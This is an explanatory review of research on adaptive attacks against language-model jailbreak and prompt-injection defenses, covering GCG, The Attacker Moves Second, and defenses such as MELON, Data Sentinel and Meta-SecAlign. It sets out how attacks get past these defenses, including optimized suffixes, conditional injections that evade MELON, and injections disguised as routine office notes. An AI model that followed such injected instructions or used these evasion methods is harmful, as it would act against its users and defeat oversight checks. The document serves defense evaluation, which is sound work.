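# Adaptive attacks and the case against published jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses

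## The problem, and the 2023 test of aligned models

Published defenses for language models tend to look strong because their designers test them against old or weak attacks. Most fail once an attacker studies the defense and adapts to it. This argument comes from Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Milad Nasr of OpenAI, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich and a changing group of co-authors. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues make the case most fully in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They attacked twelve published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

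A language model is a neural network that reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers train the network further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, a step called alignment. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to produce what this training taught it to refuse. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes an early jailbreak of ChatGPT in which users said they were researchers studying harmful output and asked for help writing test cases of things a model should never say.

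In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in data that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, give the example of an email assistant that opens an online PDF for its user and deletes the user's messages because of instructions hidden in the file.

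People write many of these attacks by hand, but a program can also search for them. Researchers call the result an adversarial example, which is an input optimized to make a neural network behave wrongly. The idea comes from image classifiers, where small changes to the pixels can produce whatever wrong label the attacker wants. Simple attacks kept breaking new defenses for these classifiers for a decade.

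The search's success depends partly on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change to each number in the input would raise or lower a chosen output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs.

A static attack is a fixed text written before the defense existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the specific defense being tested. For both, researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of test scenarios, or of attempts, in which the attacker's goal is reached. The per-scenario rate can be much higher than the per-attempt rate, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success per scenario.

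### The question in June 2023

By the middle of 2023, it was well known that people could talk chatbots into misbehaving. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an aligned model stays helpful and harmless when someone constructs the worst possible input for it, and published the work later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that the models look aligned on natural inputs, but that we want them to be aligned in the worst case.

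The paper's threat model covers both malicious users and malicious third parties, but its main aim is to measure worst-case behavior, much as an engineer might test a self-driving car in adversarial situations that no real attacker would stage. It assumes white-box access but realistically limits the attacker to controlling the user's own message. The attacker can't change the earlier conversation or the marker that the chat software adds to open the model's turn.

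That restriction makes the attack harder. One of the two attacks comes from work in which the attacker could control every token up to the start of the model's output. Here, the closing marker comes between the attacker's text and the output, so the attacker has to steer the output without controlling the tokens immediately before it.

The 2023 test used toxic language as the attacker's goal because a program can check for it. The check was crude, as the paper acknowledges. It counted an attack as a success if any word from a list of toxic words appeared in the output. The model always picked its most probable token, so the same input always gave the same reply. The attacks optimized a simpler target than toxicity, the probability that the reply would *begin* with a chosen toxic phrase, because a model that started that way was found to carry on without further pushing.

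### Two text attacks that mostly failed

The first of the two attacks, ARCA, comes from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023). It changes one token at a time and holds the rest fixed. At each position, it ranks every token in the vocabulary using a fast estimate of its score, computed partly from gradients. It then runs the model on the highest-ranked candidates to get their exact scores, keeps the best one and moves to the next position.

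GBDA, which Chuan Guo and colleagues introduced in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), uses gradients to adjust a table of probabilities with one row per position in the text and one column per token in the vocabulary. It picks tokens only when the optimization stops, taking the most probable one from each row to form the attack text.

Carlini and colleagues ran both on three open models. GPT-2 had no chat or alignment training, and LLaMA had no alignment training. Vicuna was a version of LLaMA that its developers had tuned to avoid toxic output. Each test case gave the model a harmless conversation, to which the attack could add up to 30 tokens, either before or after the user's question. To succeed, the attack had to make the model produce one to three tokens of toxic text.

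| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (not aligned) | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (not aligned) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (aligned) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of test cases. If anything, they overstate the attacks' success, because the word check counted a few failures as successes. In one case, Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was kidding and offered to help.

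In the second column, ARCA's success rate falls from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna. This could be because alignment made Vicuna robust, or because the attacks are too weak to find adversarial inputs that exist. The LLaMA row offers some support for the second explanation, since ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time when its tokens came before the question, even though LLaMA had not been aligned.

### Tests with a guaranteed answer

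To separate the two explanations, the 2023 test used an idea that Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had developed for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). Researchers give the attack a problem that is guaranteed to have a solution and check whether the attack finds it. In one published defense evaluation that the 2022 paper re-examined, the original attack found the guaranteed solution 4% of the time.

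For text, building such problems takes brute force. The authors proceeded roughly like this:

1. Take a snippet of text from Wikipedia, say one ending in "Barack".
2. Put every possible sequence of a given length in front of it, or a random million of them if there are too many, and record what GPT-2 writes next each time.
3. Look for snippets where the answer is almost always the same. After "Barack" the model nearly always writes "Obama", but if the text in front happens to be "The first name [", it will probably write a closing bracket.
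4. Make the rarest observed output the target. The attack now has to find some text, any text, that produces it.

Each of these tests has a solution, because the brute-force search has already found one. The rarity of the target was fixed at one in a million, and the eight sets of tests varied in difficulty, with the attacker controlling 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens.

ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. Letting the attacks use more tokens than the known solution needed made the tests easier. With ten times as many, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

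A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the Vicuna result. Suppose the odds are even that a harmful input exists for a given test case. If none exists, ARCA is certain to fail. If one does exist, and ARCA misses as often as it did on the solvable tests, it still fails 89% of the time. A failure should therefore raise the probability that the model is robust in that case only from 50% to about 53%. A success would have proved that a harmful input exists.

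The calculation uses GPT-2 as a stand-in for Vicuna, which is the experiment's main weakness. Brute force took too much compute to run on anything larger. The paper argues that GPT-2 is the easier target, so an attack that fails there is unlikely to do better on an aligned model. That seems right, but the targets in these tests were harmless rare tokens, and nobody knew whether toxic replies from Vicuna were rarer or more common than one in a million. The tests establish that the attacks were weak, but leave open whether there were any adversarial prompts to find for Vicuna.

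### Images

The third experiment used models that read images as well as text. In such a model, a vision network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another layer converts those numbers into the form the language model uses internally for tokens. Every step from the pixels to the probabilities of the reply is smooth, so gradients can be computed all the way back to the pixels.

The attack uses projected gradient descent, a standard method. It starts from an image of random noise, computes how each pixel should change to make the chosen harmful opening more probable, adjusts all the pixels slightly, and repeats for up to 500 steps. Carlini and colleagues ran it on four open models: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. It succeeded in 100% of cases on all four. Asked for a nasty letter to a neighbor, Mini GPT-4 wrote a polite complaint about noise when given a random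 image and a stream of abuse when given the optimized one.

Pixels are much easier to attack than words because a pixel can get slightly brighter, and a gradient predicts what a slight change will do. An attacker can only change a token by swapping it for a different one, and that change may be too large for the prediction to hold. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted a month later, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that it is easy to directly optimize the numbers that represent the input inside the model if they don't have to correspond to words. But the optimized numbers typically match no sequence of tokens that anyone could type.

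The 100% needs qualifying, because the models were small and the image-reading versions of GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet public. The attack also put no tight limit on how far an image could move from its starting point, although the distances measured afterwards were small. The paper states that LLaVA was ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the average distances in its results differ by a factor of three to five.

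The attack also needs the model's weights, and an image that works on one model may fail on another. According to *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026), an image made with gradients that jailbreaks MiniGPT-4 fails on LLaVA, though the paper offers a gradient-free method that transfers better. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that current models are still vulnerable to images made with gradients, even when the attacker computes those gradients through the vision network alone.

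### The conjecture, and what became of it

Carlini and colleagues ended by conjecturing that a better optimization attack on text may be able to get harmful output from an otherwise aligned model. Their reasons were that the images showed some internal inputs make these models misbehave, and that the solvable tests showed text attacks miss answers that exist. They called it a conjecture because an image can reach internal states that no sentence reaches, so the success of the images doesn't prove that text can do the same.

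It took about a month. Zou and colleagues, with Carlini and Nasr among the co-authors, published an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, which it optimizes so that the reply will open with an agreement to do what the user asked. In symbols, it looks for the suffix that minimizes

L(x) = −log p(target opening | x),

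where x is the whole input. At each step GCG uses gradients to list, for every position in the suffix, the 256 replacement tokens most likely to lower L. It draws 512 single-token swaps at random from those lists, runs the model on each to get the true value, and keeps the best. Five hundred such steps come to some 256,000 trial inputs for one suffix.

The method closely resembles AutoPrompt, from 2020. AutoPrompt fixes one position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG considers all positions at every step. On Vicuna, GCG got the model to output an exact harmful string in 88% of 100 cases, against 25% for AutoPrompt and 0% for GBDA. On the looser task of getting the model to comply with a harmful instruction, GCG reached 99%, AutoPrompt 95% and GBDA 4%, so the 2020 optimizer did nearly as well on Vicuna once it had the right objective. Llama-2, which Meta had aligned more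 heavily, was more resistant, and GCG succeeded in 57% of cases on exact strings and 56% on harmful instructions.

The suffixes also worked on models whose weights Zou and colleagues had never seen. They tried several suffixes on each of 388 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any suffix worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and only 2.1% on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT figures were partly due to a lucky choice of source model, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations and attacks transfer well between a model and another trained to imitate it.

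The conjecture was right about small open models, but easy automated attacks on text did not overtake what people could write by hand. For a while it had looked as if they might, as with images, and Zou and colleagues expected them to. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, wrote in *Position*, a paper on the field's lack of progress, that optimization over text remains extremely inefficient and close to random search, and that the best attacks now often come from human experts.

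Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) measured this for prompt injection in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model works with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools while reading data that may contain injections. An attack counts as successful only if the model carries out the forbidden action, such as sending an email. They compared GCG with TAP, a black-box method in which one language model writes candidate injections, another scores the target's responses, and the search continues from the best candidates. Across 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal on the small open model Qwen3-4B, the best version of GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts, while TAP, which had no access to the model's weights, succeeded in 45.2%.

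Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based suggestions with random ones and changed nothing else. On two of the four task domains, about 33% of attempts succeeded with random suggestions, compared with about 25% with gradients. The gradients, which had made the image attacks so easy, contributed almost nothing here.

GCG did even worse against newer commercial models. Injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded in under 2% of attempts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, but at least one of four runs succeeded in 30% of the task combinations.

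Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, interpret these findings as showing that optimization attacks are less effective on larger and more recent models. The evidence for the commercial models is narrower. Outsiders don't have GPT-5's weights, so Hofer and colleagues could test only whether attacks built on a single four-billion-parameter model also work on it. They note that attacks optimized on several models at once might transfer better.

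Text optimization is still improving for attackers who have the model's weights. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents such as Claude Code a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and let them write and test new ones in a loop. The best new algorithm made Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, output a chosen word in all 50 held-out test cases. The best earlier automated method, after careful tuning, reached 82%. Making a model print one word is much easier than making it send an email, but the target was a large model with a built-in defense. Most of the gain came from recombining and retuning existing attacks.

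A defense that survives GCG may only have survived a weak search, as the solvable tests showed for the attacks GCG replaced. Nasr and colleagues found that people testing defenses in 2025 who used an optimization attack at all typically ran a generic one, such as GCG, unchanged.

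## The 2025 test of twelve published defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each of the twelve defenses. The paper came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Two of the researchers had worked on defenses in the test. Chawin Sitawarin, who built the paper's search attack, co-wrote StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff wrote the web page the paper cites for Prompt Sandwiching.

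The test assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who may know how the defense works. Its aim was to find out whether anyone could break these defenses at all, whatever resources it took. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense that can be broken in a day on a GPU cluster is not secure in the way a good cipher is.

### The attack loop

All the attacks follow the same four steps:

1. Propose some candidate attack texts.
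2. Score each one by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update whatever produces the candidates, and start again.

The paper uses four versions of this loop. The gradient version is GCG, which the team ran only against a defense called RPO.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model with no safety training gets five rounds to write an attack, and after each round it receives the defended system's response and a score. It runs 32 separate sessions like this per test case. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacker model's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The attacker model also gets the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense.

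The search version imitates evolution. Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro takes a selection of earlier attempts and the target's responses, and writes eight new variants at a time. A second model rates each variant from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The program stores the best attempts in a grid sorted by length and diversity, which keeps the search from settling too early on variations of one idea. It can send the target up to 800 queries per scenario.

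The fourth version uses people, who go through the same steps by hand.

Automatic scores can be misleading. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attack got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. That result is weak evidence about the defense, so the team checked every successful attack by hand.

### Results for the twelve defenses

The table gives Nasr and colleagues' main results. The static attack is an injection that comes with AgentDojo. A dash marks a defense tested on other benchmarks. The AgentDojo figures are for Gemini-2.5 Pro, except where the defense is itself a trained model.

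| Defense | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | search |
| RPO | – | 98% | reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | – | 100% | reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | – | 100% | reinforcement learning |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% (its designers' figure) | 96% | search |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | search |
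| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | search |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | search |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | search |
| Data Sentinel | near 0% (its designers' figure) | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | reinforcement learning |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | search |

The AgentDojo percentages are shares of 80 scenarios. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones partly because they could retry, but the search rarely needed many of its 800 tries. Against Gemini-2.5 Pro with no defense, half of the successful searches found a working injection within 13 queries. With Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, half did so within 14.

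### Prompting defenses

Spotlighting separates the user's request from the data the model retrieves with special delimiters. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data to keep the model on task. The paper reports static success rates "as low as 1%" for these two, but that figure comes from running Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, where the static attack succeeded in 30% of scenarios with no defense, neither defense lowered even that attack's success rate by much.

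Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's action as a step the model had to take before it could complete the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't help against these injections, because they don't require the model to abandon it.

RPO defends against jailbreaks by adding text to the prompt to make the model refuse harmful requests. It uses gradients to find this text and tunes it against a collection of known attacks. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and GCG did so 96% of the time. One successful jailbreak framed the request as research for a spy thriller.

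### Training on known attacks

Three of the defenses change the model itself. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign target prompt injection. StruQ puts untrusted data in a separate type of message and trains the model to ignore any instructions in that data.

Meta-SecAlign builds on the same idea, as Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta SecAlign*, explain. They take an ordinary request with some data attached and insert an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of the data. In one of their examples, the user wants a recipe for an omelette and the data also contains a question about the origins of yoga. The good response is the recipe, and the bad one is about yoga. Training then minimizes

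−log σ( β log [π(good | x) / π₀(good | x)] − β log [π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x)] ),

where x is the input with the injection in it, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original, undefended model, β is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the new model comes to prefer the good response more strongly than the original model did.

Chen and colleagues measured 1.9% success for AgentDojo's static attack with Prompt Sandwiching also on. The search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios without Prompt Sandwiching and 99% with it. The reinforcement-learning attacker got the model to print a set phrase in every case against StruQ, typically by imitating the system's own instructions.

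Nasr and colleagues compare this to the history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of weak attacks never carried over to new ones, though generating fresh attacks against the model throughout training did help. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues described a similar problem in prompt-injection defenses. Designers build their training examples from a handful of handwritten templates, and the resulting defenses recognize particular attack patterns without checking whether an embedded instruction is related to the user's task.

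Other attackers have had the same success. *SecOPD* (2026) reports a test in which Meta-SecAlign's training cut the success rate of static attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%. An attacker model trained against the defended model still succeeded on 94.0% of examples, compared with 97.9% on the undefended model.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program that classifies text as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe text. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models that their developers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is proprietary. The search attack received each filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback. This gives the attacker an advantage, since a deployed product might not reveal the score.

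The injections that got through mostly read like routine office messages, such as a note that company policy requires logging a change by deleting a temporary file. That note is suspicious only if you know that the user asked for something else. A filter that blocked such notes would also block a lot of ordinary mail.

PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate, at 71%, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini-2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*: models fine-tuned on texts labeled benign or malicious pick up narrow correlations in those texts, and then systematically reject safe inputs. Chaowei Xiao co-wrote both that paper and PIGuard.

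### Secret checks, and MELON as a worked example

The last two defenses rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the system flags the data, because something in it has presumably diverted the model. Nasr and colleagues tried to get a model assigned to classify sentiment to detect spam instead, and the reverse. Their attacker learned to redefine the task rather than replace it, for instance by presenting sentiment as one clue to whether a message is spam. The detector didn't flag the attacks, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

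*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) had described a less demanding way to bypass Data Sentinel a few months earlier. The request for the key is recognizable, so an injection can tell the model to do one thing when that request is present and another when it is absent. The attack requires no computation or access to the model's weights.

MELON fails in a similar way. Its starting point, in Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, is that an assistant's next action normally depends on what the user asked for. Once an injection has taken over, the action depends almost entirely on the data. In symbols,

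P(action | user's task, earlier actions, data) ≈ P(action | data).

To test for this, MELON runs the assistant once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as a request to summarize. The second run includes all the data retrieved so far. A harmless document should give the assistant no reason to use any tools in that run. If the document contains an injected order to send an email, the assistant may send the email in both runs, even though the neutral request doesn't call for it.

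MELON compares each tool call in the first run with a list of every call from the second, and stops the assistant if any pair is similar enough. It needs the list because matching calls can occur at different times. The first run may finish the user's task before starting the injected one, while the second goes straight to the injected task.

MELON doesn't raise an alarm when a tool call appears only in the second run. Zhu and colleagues chose this because many injections fail to distract the assistant from the user's task, and stopping for each one would interrupt legitimate work. With an extra defensive prompt, MELON let through 0.32% of attacks on GPT-4o.

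So an injection escapes if it makes the assistant act in the first run but not in the second. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack had no information about MELON but found such injections by luck and succeeded in 76% of scenarios. The team then gave the attacker full details of the paper and the code. It soon began writing conditional injections, which ask for the malicious action but add that a system only summarizing the text should ignore it, and the success rate rose to 95%. These injections make the hijacked assistant's action depend on the task again, which violates the assumption MELON relies on.

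Llama-3.3-70B was also the model that MELON protected worst against static attacks, 23% of which succeeded. No static attacks succeeded on the other three models, but adaptive attacks had success rates of 89% on Gemini-2.5 Pro, 84% on Meta-SecAlign and 71% on GPT-5 Mini.

An attacker may not need much expertise to learn a defense's secrets. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes giving the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defense to coding assistants such as Claude Code. The assistants worked out the defenses' hidden prompts and assumptions and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

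### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. Contestants typed an injection, watched the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether the attack had succeeded. Shorter injections earned more points, and the shortest one for each challenge won $200. The organizers hid the models' names and didn't say whether a defense was running.

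Contestants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search succeeded in 69% within its 800 queries. This compares many people's combined attempts with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues point out that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and that the search would probably do better if it were restarted several times.

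The success rate per submission, by contrast, was under 15% for most models, with or without a defense. MELON cut it from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini-2.5 Pro. But Spotlighting seemed to raise it on several models, and the rate on Gemini-2.5 Flash went from 28.8% to 43.7%.

Delimiters probably didn't make the model easier to fool. Contestants could submit as often as they liked, and the scoring encouraged anyone with a working injection to resubmit shorter versions, so the rate partly reflects how people played. The contest also tested each defense on only one pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal.

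Three of the defended entries are 0.0%: MELON on Gemini-2.5 Pro without extended reasoning, and Protect AI on two settings of GPT-5. These seem to conflict with the claim that people beat every challenge. Rounding could explain them, since one success in more than 2,000 submissions would appear as 0.0%. So could a difference in scoring, since the contest required the assistant to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the paper's main text counts only the attacker's goal.

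### How well the headline holds up

The headline success rate of over 90% holds for eight of the twelve defenses if MELON's result on Llama-3.3-70B counts. The detailed results list Protect AI and Model Armor at exactly 90%, although the text puts them above it. The choice of model affects the claim more than this discrepancy does, as the last column here shows.

| Defense | Median queries to first success, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
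|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 20 | 58% | 71% |

The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks much better than the other models did. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger attack budget would break it too, but they didn't test this. A single search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so an attacker would have to use the extra budget for parallel runs.

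The paper also concludes that prompting defenses add no robustness, but its own results for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini suggest otherwise. The search attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75% with no defense. Results vary considerably between runs of the search, but a 28-point gap over 80 scenarios is probably too large to be chance. The contest provides no evidence of a benefit, though, because people's success rates on GPT-5 Mini stayed below 1% with and without Spotlighting.

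Some of the best evidence for the paper's argument also comes from GPT-5 Mini, on which the static attack succeeded in 0% of scenarios even with no defense. A new defense tested on that model with that attack would have received a perfect score even if it did nothing.

PromptGuard reduced Gemini-2.5 Pro's utility by only two percentage points, so the statement that all the filters substantially reduce utility is too broad. But PromptGuard also stopped very few attacks, since 26% of static attacks succeeded with it, compared with 30% without it.

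Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to compare defenses, because they tested each defense on its original paper's benchmark and used different attacks. They also left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan their actions before reading any untrusted data, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Replies from the defenders

Neither MELON's designers nor Data Sentinel's seem to have responded publicly. In February 2026, MELON's official code repository, ucsb-mlsec/MELON, still had its original description, with no mention of the attack.

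In the February 2026 version of the Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues cite the attack and concede that their model, like all existing defenses, is still vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. That version also includes a GCG test in which the larger model printed the attacker's chosen word in 47.3% of cases, so the paper didn't evaluate the defense on static attacks alone.

Some of the same researchers, joined by Sitawarin, later blamed the failure on the weak, fixed attacks in the training data and on the training loss itself (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *SecPO*). The loss compares the new model with the original one on inputs that contain an injection. The original model tends to obey injections, so the comparison keeps the new model close to insecure behavior. To fix this, they compute the original model's probabilities on the clean input and train on injections that an automated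 search has strengthened.

They then reran the 800-query search on the same 80 scenarios with a different base model, Qwen3.6-27B. One of the original attack's authors confirmed the setup. The search succeeded in 65 scenarios against the undefended model, in 63 after Meta-SecAlign's training, and in 7 after the new training.

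## The standard of testing they ask for, and the objections to it

The standard comes from research on image classifiers. In 2017 almost nobody who published a defense for these classifiers tested it against an adaptive attack. About a third did in 2018, and nearly everyone did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether the defenses had improved along with the testing. They picked thirteen from leading machine-learning conferences and at least partly broke every one. The designers of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results.

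Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without working out what the new defense required.

### One of the thirteen

"The Odds are Odd" is a detector that Roth and colleagues published in 2019. It assumes that adversarial images are fragile: random noise should barely change the classifier's scores for an ordinary photograph, but should change them a lot for an adversarial one. For every class i other than the predicted class y, the detector adds up two terms:

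noise term: the average over random noise δ of [zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)]

confidence term: z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)

Here x is the image and zᵢ(x) is the classifier's score for class i. The noise term is large if noise tends to flip the prediction to class i, and the confidence term is large if the classifier's confidence in its prediction is unusually high. The detector rejects the image if their sum is too large for at least one class.

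Standard attacks can be detected by one term or the other. An attack that pushes the wrong answer's score as high as possible produces abnormal confidence. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops at the border between two classes, where a little noise flips the answer. The designers' own adaptive attack made images whose classification didn't change under noise, but the classifier was still too confident about them. The designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

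Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for an adversarial image with ordinary scores. They took a normal photograph x_t from another class and altered the attacked image x′ to minimize

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

the squared distance between the two sets of scores. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none, which is fewer than the ordinary photographs it flags by mistake.

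The same attack would have had trouble with another of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All. That defense keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image make the scores jump. A gradient then describes only a tiny region around the image and gives an attack almost no guidance. Tramèr and colleagues overcame this by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, which cut the classifier's accuracy under attack from the reported 13.1% to 0%.

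A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) asked why one kind of automated black-box attack wouldn't be enough to test all thirteen defenses. Croce and Hein had already run an automated suite called AutoAttack on four of them. On two of those four, it succeeded only partially, while the handmade attacks succeeded completely. More generally, somebody can build a weak defense that happens to stop any given attack, so old attacks are useful only as a sanity check.

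Researchers kept making the old mistakes. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, described an image defense that a top security conference had just accepted. Changing one line of code reduced its accuracy to 0%. The designers added a new component, but another one-line change broke the revised defense too.

### What changes with text

In adaptive attacks on image models, a person wrote some code, and a gradient program that needed little compute then found better attacks than any human could. Nasr and colleagues point out that this is unusual in computer security, where experts normally devise the serious attacks and use programs to help. Attacks on text models are closer to the usual pattern, since skilled people still outperformed automated attacks in 2025.

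Nasr and colleagues want AI companies to use human testers who know the details of every defense in the system. The people who attacked the defenses in their own contest didn't have that information. This hardly weakens the finding that people broke the defenses, but a defense that survived such a contest would have passed an easier test than the one the paper recommends.

Automated tools can also now do some of the testing that once needed people. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could comprehensively evaluate a defense. By 2025 a search program had found a way around MELON on its own. Nasr and colleagues say only that human attacks remain valuable "at least for now".

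### Four demands on defense authors

Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons from their results. The first is not to rely on small, fixed test sets. In most of machine learning, a model that has overfitted to known cases can still be partly useful, but in security the attacker chooses the next case and has good reason to choose one unlike the known ones.

They also ask authors to run automated attacks but to treat passing them as a minimum. Designers shouldn't tune a defense to beat one of these attacks, because that would only turn the attack into another fixed test.

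The third demand is that designers spend time attacking their own defense by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. They should then release the code and give other people an easy way to interact with the system.

Finally, authors shouldn't blindly trust a language model to judge whether an attack worked. Such judges can be attacked in the same ways as the models they grade, and they also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, used the classifier from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, as an output filter. It rejected 64.3% of Llama-2-chat's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

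They also showed how easy it is to game a benchmark by filtering outputs with its own judge. They used Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, to filter the outputs of five models on a benchmark that also uses it as the judge. Measured toxicity had ranged from 32% to 92% across the models, and it fell to exactly 0% for all five. The result was guaranteed, because the filter had already removed everything the judge would score as toxic.

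### What a failed attack proves

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal". The designer claims that no attack works, but a test can try only some attacks, so it can't prove a defense safe even if none of them succeeds. Random testing is especially weak. A system that fails one time in a billion would pass a million random trials more than 99.9% of the time.

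A failed attack is still evidence, and its weight depends on how good the attack is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula. Let q₁ be the probability that a test breaks a system with elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it breaks one with acceptable risk. If the test fails, the odds that the risk is elevated are multiplied by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

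If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed test cuts the odds ninefold, which lowers a 50% suspicion to 10%. If q₀ is 0.85, because the testers break almost everything, the suspicion falls only to 40%. Kaur chose these values for illustration, and they are hard to estimate for a real team of testers. Problems with a guaranteed solution, like those in the 2023 test, are one way to estimate q₁.

Fixed test sets do badly by this measure when the harm is rare. Kaur compares a model that misbehaves once in a thousand prompts with one that misbehaves half as often. A clean result on 520 prompts lowers the odds that the tested model is the worse one by only 23%. Even this small reduction assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, and an attacker will deliberately choose prompts that don't.

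### Is the field making progress?

In their ICML 2026 paper, "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", Rando and colleagues argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

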